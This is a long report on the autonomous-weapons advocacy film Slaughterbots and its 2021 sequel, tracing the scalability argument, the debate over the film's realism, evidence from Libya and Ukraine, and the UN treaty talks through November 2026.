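# Slaughterbots and advocacy films as a policy tactic for AI scientists

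## How and why Slaughterbots was made, 2012–2017

*Slaughterbots* is a 7-minute, 47-second fictional film about small flying robots that find and kill people without a human operator. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. It is an advocacy film, made to win support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Russell showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva in November 2017, and a sequel followed in 2021.

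An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to what most people in the debate use. It excludes the military drones of the 2000s and 2010s, because a person flies those remotely and decides when to fire. It does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious. Russell's 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compares autonomy in weapons to a chess program. The programmer writes the program but does not choose its moves, and the program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose its victims, because that choice depends on what the weapon's camera picks up after launch.

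### The campaign for a ban and the Geneva talks

Human Rights Watch argued for a ban in its November 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, and in April 2013 it and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. At first they argued largely that machines might make mistakes, such as failing to tell a soldier from a civilian or shooting a child holding a toy gun. A 2013 UN report by the human rights investigator Christof Heyns raised similar worries. Angela Kane, then the UN's head of disarmament, pressed governments to move the question from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries backed taking it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

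The CCW is a UN treaty whose protocols each ban or restrict a type of weapon, such as booby traps, incendiary weapons or lasers designed to blind. Any member state may propose a further protocol, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. This made the treaty attractive to campaigners, as did the precedent of 1995, when its members banned blinding lasers pre-emptively.

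The drawback was the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any state present block a decision. Prizeman (2026), in a paper for the UN disarmament office, describes a preference for consensus across UN disarmament negotiations, whatever the formal rules of a particular body. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a newsletter by peace activists who follow the talks, is harsher and calls the practice a veto that states have used systematically for years. A film that won over most delegations would therefore achieve little at the CCW if the remaining few still objected.

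Informal talks among experts began in 2014. At the end of 2016 the Review Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to discuss the subject, but not to negotiate a treaty. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), the Campaign's own record of the talks, the group's first session was postponed from April 2017 to August and then cancelled because member states had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the money, had paid nothing since 2010. It paid what it owed later in the year, and the group first met on 13 November.

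### The scalability argument

Russell heard about the campaign in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed its Northern California committee, to which he belonged. He was not persuaded by the claim that machines could not tell civilians from combatants. He told Zeta Alpha in *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* that the claim was something of an insult to an AI researcher, and that he was willing to bet his field could solve the problem. The objection also gets weaker as the technology improves.

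Russell arrived at a different objection, the scalability argument. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so the size of an attack depends on how many trained people the attacker has. Without pilots, the attacker can launch as many weapons as they can afford. In an interview with Lucien Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that if a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software repeats the task and the company buys more hardware when it needs to.

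Russell's argument applies only to large numbers of weapons. In 2017 he thought human pilots would do better than autonomous systems if there were only a few dozen weapons to fly. But nobody could supply pilots for tens of thousands, so weapons at that scale have to be autonomous. Russell therefore classes them as potential weapons of mass destruction, and in some ways as worse than nuclear weapons. A swarm could kill only the men of a city, or only the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a threshold that both sides would recognise.

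This reasoning shapes the treaty that Russell wants. He does not claim that a ban would keep every such weapon away from terrorists. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps large quantities of chemical weapons off the market, partly by requiring manufacturers to check their customers, though it has not made the weapons difficult to produce. A narrower treaty might work as well, banning weapons aimed at people but allowing autonomous submarines, which will not be sold by the million.

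Russell made his case to CCW delegates in Geneva in 2015, hoping to appeal to national self-interest where moral arguments had failed. By his own account, this made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. That July, FLI released an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it, and according to Russell's essay, the signatories included 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. Newspapers around the world covered the letter and the *Financial Times* supported a ban, but the American and British governments did not change their position.

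### Why a film

Russell concluded that officials had not understood the argument well enough to reject it. His main evidence, he told Crowder, was a meeting with a very senior US Defense Department official. The official said with a straight face that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The researchers were not worried about that. Russell reasoned that if someone so senior had missed the point, probably everyone else had too.

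Russell thought the press made matters worse by illustrating nearly every article about autonomous weapons with a Terminator, which led readers to take them for science fiction. In a statement that Gizmodo printed, he also complained that ministers and military lawyers were still arguing over whether a machine could ever be "truly autonomous" while the technology moved ahead. A film could skip the definitions and show what a large number of these weapons would do.

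This diagnosis fits some of the opposition better than the rest. The Pentagon official, whom Russell does not name, had evidently misunderstood. But Russell attributes his cool reception in 2015 to the American and British delegations' desire to keep a military advantage over rivals who would develop AI weapons of their own. A government with that motive may understand the scalability argument and still refuse a treaty, and a clearer picture of the weapon would probably not change its mind.

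### Writing and production

Russell wrote a one-page treatment, a summary of how a short film might go. He then happened to meet people who could produce it, from the British film and digital effects company Space Digital. After an exchange of ideas, they wrote a script and revised it repeatedly. Russell said that little of his treatment remained by the end. The best-known part of the film, a chief executive's sales talk, was entirely the company's idea. FLI agreed to pay once the script was roughly settled, and Stewart Sugg then directed the film.

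Effects artists generated all of the film's drones by computer, including the one that sits in the chief executive's hand. Crowder mistakenly assumed that the drone in the opening scene was a real aircraft under remote control.

The team had been calling the weapons "drones" because they had no better word, although the term properly means an aircraft with a remote pilot. American officials disliked this usage because they did not want their piloted drones drawn into the treaty talks. The film is set after the weapons have come into common use, so the team tried to imagine what people would call them by then. "Slaughterbots" was one of ten or fifteen candidates, and Russell thinks it came from the production side.

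### The story

The film opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, on stage presenting a palm-sized drone in the style of a phone launch. The drone dodges about, then detonates a small explosive charge against a mannequin's head, and the audience applauds. A recording on the screen behind him shows the drones killing several men, and he assures the audience that they were all "bad guys". The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons* quotes his main argument that people get emotional and disobey orders, so the weapons should make the decisions. The scene presents the weapon as a consumer product built from familiar parts, and the removal of human judgement as a selling point. It was convincing enough that many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the talk was real.

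The chief executive then turns to bulk orders. As a swarm pours out of a cargo plane, he says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city, which illustrates the scalability argument. He also says that nothing can stop the drones. When Crowder asked whether that was salesmanship, Russell replied that of course the man would say so, but that he himself knew of no effective countermeasure.

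Simulated news reports then interrupt the presentation. Drones have attacked the US Capitol and killed a selected group of senators, and nobody can determine who sent them. The reports are meant to show that the weapons will spread beyond the customers in the first scene, and that politicians in the most powerful country are as vulnerable as anyone else.

The last attacks are on universities. According to CNN (2017), thousands of students die on a dozen campuses as some drones blow holes in the walls and others go in after particular people. The victims are politically active, so the threat now extends to anyone with a traceable opinion.

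The attack on the Capitol is the weakest illustration of Russell's thesis, because it might take only a few dozen drones, and by his reckoning human pilots could fly that many. The cargo plane and the simultaneous attacks on universities are much closer to what he fears.

Russell appears at the end for about forty seconds. He says the film is more than speculation because it combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist. In his view, AI could do enormous good, even in defence, but letting machines choose to kill people would devastate security and freedom. He adds that thousands of his fellow researchers agree, and that there is still time to prevent this, though not much. Ending this way lets a named scientist vouch for the fiction and tell the audience that the outcome is avoidable.

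### Release, screening and reception

The best evidence points to a release date of Sunday, 12 November 2017, though published accounts disagree. GeekWire's *Killer drones unleashed*, which the Campaign's press list dates to that Sunday, describes the video as "released today", and *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, has the same date. Vice gave the release date as a Friday, and FLI's own announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* by Jessica Cussins (2017), gave it as Monday, 13 November, which was the day of the Geneva launch. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists the Campaign's side event at the Palais des Nations from 13:00 to 15:00 that Monday, the first day of the talks, and Wareham's report confirms that Russell screened the film there.

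Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador immediately responded by asking angrily why the meeting was discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had helped encourage this view. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had said that the weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics were saying 18 months.

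"The robots are not taking over the world," the chair of the talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, told reporters as the session closed on Friday, 17 November. "Humans are still in charge." He also warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue", according to Space Daily's *Calls mount for action on killer robots after UN talks*. Gill was answering complaints about the slow pace of the meeting, and he did not mention the film in the remarks the press quoted. Still, he gave the same reassurance as the Pentagon official, four days after a screening that Russell had devised to make that reassurance obsolete.

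The film was widely covered in the press. Wareham credits it with a central part in the coverage of the two weeks of meetings, and her list of articles, which is many pages long, includes the *Washington Post*, the *Guardian*, the BBC and Fox. Some of that attention would have come anyway, because reporters had taken up the subject on 6 November, when AI researchers in Australia and Canada published letters to their prime ministers. References to the Terminator films also continued, and two headlines on Wareham's list, from InfoWars and Hot Hardware, mention Skynet. Russell says that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced Terminators as the stock illustration for the subject, though he gives no count.

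Critics of autonomous weapons had relied on petitions and open letters in academic language until the film, which CNN's reporter called a "sensationalistic turn". The same people who had warned of "armed quadcopters" in the 2015 letter were now warning of "slaughterbots". CNN attributed the change to the apparent gravity of the situation.

The film's YouTube audience grew quickly. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who thought the scenario unrealistic, put it at over two million views in an article for *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December 2017. Much later, FLI gave a figure of 70 million. View counts don't show how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

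### What the 2017 meeting decided

The 86 countries at the expert meeting adopted their report by consensus on the Friday. In it they affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and recommended further meetings. A week later the CCW's annual meeting agreed to ten days of talks in 2018. The Campaign had asked for at least four weeks and wanted states to negotiate a ban by the end of 2019.

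Three more countries called for a ban during the session, bringing the total to 22. The timing suggests that the film was not the main reason. According to Wareham's record, Brazil and Iraq declared their support during the general debate on the morning of 13 November, before the film was screened at one that afternoon. Uganda declared its support after the screening, on the last day, but the record contains no evidence linking its decision to the film. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their opposition. France and Germany proposed a legally non-binding political declaration as a compromise, but Russell thought it gained little momentum.

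Russell called the agreement to continue "a small victory", because under the consensus rule a single government could have ended the process. He named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct it later. When Crowder asked about the prospects for a treaty, he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. He thought a weaker outcome was more plausible, perhaps an informal moratorium in which other countries adopted rules like the Pentagon's, which require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That might allow enough time to work towards a treaty, which might cover only weapons that target people.

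## The dispute over whether the film's scenario was realistic, 2017–2026

The academics and analysts who criticised *Slaughterbots* mostly accepted that someone could build the weapon. They doubted that anyone would want it in bulk, or that a treaty was the right response. Peter Lee, a politics and ethics scholar at the University of Portsmouth, made this case soon after the film's release, in an exchange in *The Conversation* with Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University. Lee compared the film with the panic that H. G. Wells's science fiction caused in the early twentieth century. He agreed that a tiny explosive charge could kill someone, but argued that developing such a selective weapon for mass use would cost more than terrorist groups, and most armies, could afford. He asked why anyone would go to that expense when killers in Rwanda in 1994 had murdered 850,000 people in three months,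 mainly with machetes and garden tools.

Lee gave no figures for the cost, but at least one engineer thought it would be low. In *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Weaver (2017) estimated that with a $10 million budget he could make the weapons for roughly $200 each. He was a computer security researcher who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones, so he knew the industry and had a stake in it.

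The Rwandan comparison also leaves out that murder on that scale with machetes takes a great many willing people. Russell's scalability argument is that autonomous weapons remove the need for them. Paul Scharre, who thought the film's scenario fanciful, conceded a similar point on FLI's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020). He said that security forces sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, as some did when the Eastern Bloc fell, and that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not need their cooperation.

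Wright defended the film more as a wake-up call about how conflict could change than as a realistic portrayal of what would happen without a ban. He expected guns to remain the main instruments of political violence for some time. But the targeting software, location data and face recognition already existed, and he could easily imagine someone using them in an ethnic or sectarian conflict to cull part of a city's population. Complaints about the film's details don't undermine this defense, but it claims less than Russell does when he tells viewers that the film is more than speculation.

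*The Economist* took a position between the two on 14 December 2017, when it compared the film with American military research on tiny robots. One experimental aircraft became unstable when it flew too close to a wall, and no swarm of the time could coordinate itself as the film's drones do. But palm-sized spy drones, which were science fiction in 2008, had become commonplace. The magazine thought the film might look much less fictional by 2022, when one of the research programmes was due to end. It doubted that arms control could do much about this, because everyone would know that the weapons worked.

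### Scharre's four assumptions

Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and he worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December 2017, he wrote that the film "works great" as "a piece of propaganda" but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He thought its slick production hid its leaps of logic.

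Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but objected that the film's scenario depends on four further assumptions. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes them in full: governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, there will be no effective defence, governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful".

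Russell replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. They went through Scharre's objections point by point and concluded that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction.

**Mass production.** A reader can accept the reply's conclusion about what the weapons could become and still share Scharre's doubt about what governments would choose to buy. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* objected that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones.

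Later events have weakened that objection as it applies to small armed drones in general. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how Russian volunteers and civilian engineers try out designs in garages. The state then finances, standardises and mass-produces the ones that work in battle, such as the Molniya. In the film, the weapon starts with a company and its military customers and later reaches terrorists, whereas in Russia amateurs supplied the army. But these drones are made for fighting a war, and no government is known to have ordered a swarm to kill a chosen part of a city's population, so Scharre's doubt about the purpose still stands.

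Scharre called the film's portrayal of people as defenceless a "farce". The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and trap small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. If larger drones first blew a hole in the wall, he argued, defenders could put another layer of defence behind it.

Russell had given Crowder his view of defences two and a half weeks before Scharre's article. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected a big swarm would overwhelm it. Manufacturers could harden their drones against electromagnetic pulses. A friendly swarm might fight off a hostile one, but somebody would have to station it in advance almost everywhere an attack might come.

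Weaver made the same point about cities. The Pentagon's research agency was trying to protect military convoys from swarms, and he knew of no equivalent effort for civilians. Police cannot fire bullets or lasers across a city, and a million-dollar system is far too expensive for them. He wanted the government to fund many small research projects on cheap defences that would do little harm when they missed. His point seems a fair answer to the chicken-wire argument, because the wire protects a building only if its owner expects an attack.

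Jamming has lost some of its value since then. It works by drowning out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and Weaver had noted that an autonomous weapon has no such link. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war in Ukraine, reports that AI can now steer a drone to its target after the pilot has lost contact. Short-range drones gained this ability on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. Choussat (2026), writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers, restates much of the film's case and stresses the limits of defences against drones. This evidence shows that autonomy defeats jamming, one of the defences on Scharre's list, but not that small drones are unstoppable.

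Scharre believed that governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but not the underlying technology, because hobby drones and the software to run them were already too widespread. He compared crude home-made autonomous weapons with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. Russell did not disagree, and wanted a treaty mainly to prevent a large supply of autonomous weapons. Wright also thought a ban would help by forcing governments to limit manufacture.

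Both sides expected improvised attacks but disagreed about whether attackers could use thousands of drones. In his second article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre noted that in the previous few weeks attackers had sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but still thought it unlikely that non-state groups would get enough drones to count as weapons of mass destruction.

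The forecast has held up so far. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes both state and non-state groups racing to mass-produce drones in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and elsewhere. No terrorist group has carried out anything like the film's simultaneous attacks on a dozen universities.

### Would a ban work?

Scharre also objected to the treaty itself, arguing that a ban would not stop terrorists from improvising robotic weapons and might not even cover the weapons in the film. The laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and campaigners had long warned that autonomous weapons would fail in this way. Scharre called the film's drones "actually fairly discriminate" because they hit exactly the people on their target list.

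This is a good objection to a treaty that bans weapons for being indiscriminate, but a much weaker one to a treaty that bans them for targeting people, which is the narrower treaty Russell had suggested to Crowder. In August 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that apply force directly to persons, as part of a wider set of limits, in a statement Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That rule would cover the film's drones however accurately they aimed.

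Russell and his co-authors said that Scharre's doubts about a ban were inconsistent with the historical record. They also called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. The record is mixed but supports the claim that an imperfect treaty can help. Syria used chemical weapons despite the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russell's model for a treaty, but he told Crowder that it used small amounts and drew a harsh international response. He regarded the Biological Weapons Convention as weaker because it lacks verification and places no obligations on industry.

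Wright added that the landmine treaty had halved the estimated number of casualties, and that the United States behaved as if it had joined. He admitted that the treaty on cluster munitions had not stopped Russia from using them in Syria. Lee drew the opposite lesson from a conference at The Hague in 1922–23, where governments declined to outlaw bombing from aircraft because they wanted the military advantage. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, AI researchers who would have preferred that nobody develop "killer robots", made a similar argument at a machine learning conference in 2024. They said that weapons that get banned tend to be inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are too useful for a ban to win enough support.

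Verification is the bigger problem for Russell's chemical analogy, which relies on manufacturers checking their customers. The Economist's *Once were warriors*, a review of Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, reports his view that autonomy is essentially software and so very hard to inspect. Armies now buy piloted drones openly and in large numbers, and an inspector who counts them cannot tell which will later receive software to choose their own targets. The history of earlier treaties rebuts the claim that bans never work, but it does not show how anyone would check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons.

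By 2020, Scharre was less dismissive of a ban. On FLI's podcast he recalled that the laws of war had allowed landmines as long as armies marked and recorded their minefields. Many armies scattered mines from the air instead, and campaigners responded by seeking a complete ban. He suggested that one could make the same argument about autonomous weapons, since armies might not use them responsibly even if responsible use is possible in theory. He called this a "pretty reasonable and defensible argument", though he did not adopt it.

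Scharre's second *IEEE Spectrum* article had already narrowed the dispute. In its opening, which his think tank, CNAS, published on 2 February 2018, he thanked Russell's group for a thorough reply and said he wanted to show readers where the two sides differed, without arguing further. He wrote that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". This seems right, because no engineering test in 2018 could have settled whether armies would buy whatever they could and defenders would be too slow, as Russell expected, or governments would adapt, as Scharre expected.

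### The drone in Libya

The first supposed confirmation of the film came from Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which government forces pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported that remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted the troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said the operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

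Newspapers reported that autonomous robots might have hunted people for the first time. James Vincent of *The Verge*, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, found that the panel had not stated outright that any autonomous weapon had killed anyone, or that the weapons were disconnected from their operators during the attacks. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told Vincent that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it was hard to tell which weapons had caused which casualties.

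Another analyst, Zachary Kallenborn, thought the report heavily implied autonomous use, but said nobody could be sure because a Kargu-2 that picks its own targets looks exactly like one under manual control. Whether such a use would be the first also depends on how an autonomous weapon is defined. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles an area and dives on any radar it detects, and a loose enough definition would also include landmines.

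Libya is therefore weak evidence for the film's scenario. If the panel was right, autonomous weapons attacked soldiers and vehicles in retreat, and there is no sign that anyone used them to pick out civilians. The Red Cross said in 2021 that armies still used autonomous weapons mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods and away from civilians. Russell wrote in a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that autonomous weapons were already in use in some conflicts. Both statements can be true, because a weapon that homes in on radar is autonomous but very different from the one in the film.

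### Small drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much larger test. Both armies rely on first-person view (FPV) drones, small explosive drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. AI has mostly taken over the last stretch of the flight. A person chooses the target, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. A CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers found that this kind of guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. It also found that people still made all the decisions to attack, and The Decoder reports that no system on the battlefield found, selected and engaged targets on its own.

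Russell told Crowder in 2017 that the necessary AI was "basically available", and that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. By early 2026 Russia and Ukraine had been fighting each other with drones for nearly four years, and Bateman and Feldstein were still asking why full autonomy had not appeared. Part of the answer is technical. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, explains that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets or to retrain the model for new conditions. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in September 2026, reported that the technology still could not fully replace the operator.

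An army at the front needs a more reliable weapon than the attackers in the film do. It has its own soldiers nearby and cannot waste many drones on the wrong target. Russell thought a slaughterbot would need to work only half the time, because someone who wants to kill many people can send more. The slow arrival of full autonomy in Ukraine is therefore stronger evidence against his timetable than against the danger he described.

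The film has proved largely right about the hardware. By 2026 small lethal drones were cheap enough to throw away, and armies used them in great numbers. Neither the film's palm-sized killer drone nor the autonomous mass killing of civilians selected by face, ethnicity or opinion has appeared. According to Choussat, most of the necessary technology is already at the front, but in separate machines, such as fist-sized reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous weapons that can track people.

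The human role is shrinking, however. "We're not at full independent 'killer robot' level," a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A colleague said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Vasyl Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda on AI in the Ukrainian army quotes praise for software that can pick out a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using one manufacturer's autonomous drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will completely replace human targeting.

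Ukraine may have already tested drones with full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no such systems and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, a position that is hard to reconcile with the guidance software its units use every day.

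Scharre argued in October 2025 that competition for speed would eventually push people out of decisions like these, though he expected the change to take decades. A year later, NPR reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

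## The 2021 sequel and the treaty talks up to November 2026

FLI released the sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The title imitates computer code for killing anything a machine recognises as human. The company that made the first film also made this one, under the name Space Film & VFX. According to Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots*, the company took seven weeks to develop the script, film in Hungary, Dubai and the UK, and add the effects.

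The sequel is set in a world where governments have let the weapons spread. Armies use them, and so does any group that wants to kill a particular person or everyone of a particular kind. The film shows further attacks on civilians, then presents a treaty as the way out.

In 2017, Russell told viewers that there was still a little time to prevent such a future. By the 2021 sequel, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that part of it was already here. Max Tegmark spoke of "the recent battlefield appearance of slaughterbots" in FLI's press release for the sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). On its web page for the film, *If Human*, FLI wrote that autonomous weapons "have arrived".

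The press release did not name the battlefield. It was most likely Libya, where the UN panel had not established that any drone chose its own human target. Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, also mentioned a swarm that the Israeli army had used in Gaza that summer to find and attack Hamas militants. Neither case resembles the mass killing of civilians in the films. Five years later, NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were still under remote human control. FLI was right that armies were moving toward autonomous weapons, but in 2021 it overstated how far they had got.

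The claim that the weapons had arrived also fit poorly with campaigners' favourite precedent, the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. ICRC (2026), an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that this ban succeeded because states adopted it before the lasers were in wide use. If a weapon has already arrived, a treaty is more urgent, but some armies also have a reason to keep the weapon.

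The sequel was more specific about the remedy than the first film, in which Russell's closing appeal did not set out the terms of a treaty. FLI took its terms from the ICRC's 2021 call for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Russell was still most worried about weapons aimed at people. In a *Guardian* interview that Jones quotes, he called them "very easily scalable" because a single truck could carry a million of them.

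Alongside the sequel, FLI asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition and published a long interview with Russell, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky, who led its work on autonomous weapons. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, announced a panel discussion with Russell, Tegmark, Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Maya Brehm of the ICRC. Russell was also giving the BBC's Reith Lectures that December, including one on AI in warfare. The first film had some support too, since the Campaign hosted its launch in Geneva, but the sequel came with a petition demanding a particular rule.

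### How many people watched

The sequel had over two million views on YouTube by 8 December 2021. Jones later put its audience at over 10 million people across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The number of viewers was probably lower, because platforms count plays rather than people.

FLI's figure of over 70 million views for the original film comes from the sequel's press release. FLI did not list the platforms it counted or say whether it included copies uploaded by other people. Prolific North printed the same number in its article about the sequel but gave no source, so the article does not independently confirm it. Scharre had put the film's YouTube audience at just over two million in December 2017. For FLI's figure to be right, the other 68 million or so views must have come later or from elsewhere. The film spread widely enough for that to be possible, but nobody outside FLI can check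 it.

### The Sixth Review Conference

Campaigners wanted the conference to approve negotiations on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called the conference the CCW's "final chance" to prove itself the right forum. Agreement looked unlikely. The expert group had met three times that year, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists proposals from its talks that range from a legally binding instrument to no new legal measures. FLI hoped the last session, in early December, would accept the ICRC's position, but according to Jones, it ended with "no consensus of any kind".

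The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December and did not agree to negotiate, but it gave the expert group ten more days of talks in 2022. The sequel's immediate aim had therefore failed within three weeks of its release. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the consensus rule, the lack of deadlines, threats to inclusivity and the absence of a common purpose, and concluded that a treaty was unlikely to come out of the CCW. It proposed negotiating a treaty elsewhere that would include a ban on weapons that target people.

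### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few objectors cannot block a resolution. Austria and a diverse group of other states sponsored three resolutions there on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In the autumn of 2025, 156 states voted for the third in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against it.

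None of these resolutions obliges a state to give up a weapon, but they did create a second forum for talks. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the ICRC's president opened the consultations by repeating their joint call for a treaty by 2026. Guterres has called the weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2025).

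The New York talks suited the films' subject better than the Geneva talks. The CCW deals mainly with the laws of war, whereas the first film is about unknown attackers who murder senators and students in a country at peace. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the chance to discuss police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to non-state groups, but most still preferred the CCW as the main forum for the time being.

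### The expert talks of 2025 and 2026

The expert group in Geneva was working under a 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as states commented on it.

Much of the argument was about scope. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it because it could exclude weapons that wound people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, so as to leave out guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues see these disputes over wording as disputes over which weapons each state would have to restrict.

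Support for negotiations still grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, though they did not specify that the result should be binding. According to the peace group WILPF, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in early 2026, after a group of African states and others joined. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported 76 states by the end of the final session in September, 70 of them CCW members.

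The military powers were not among the states that changed their position. China, Israel, Russia and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In den Bosch told reporters in March that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

### The Seventh Review Conference

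The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, and the draft under consideration called for a legally binding protocol by 2028. Guterres asked delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

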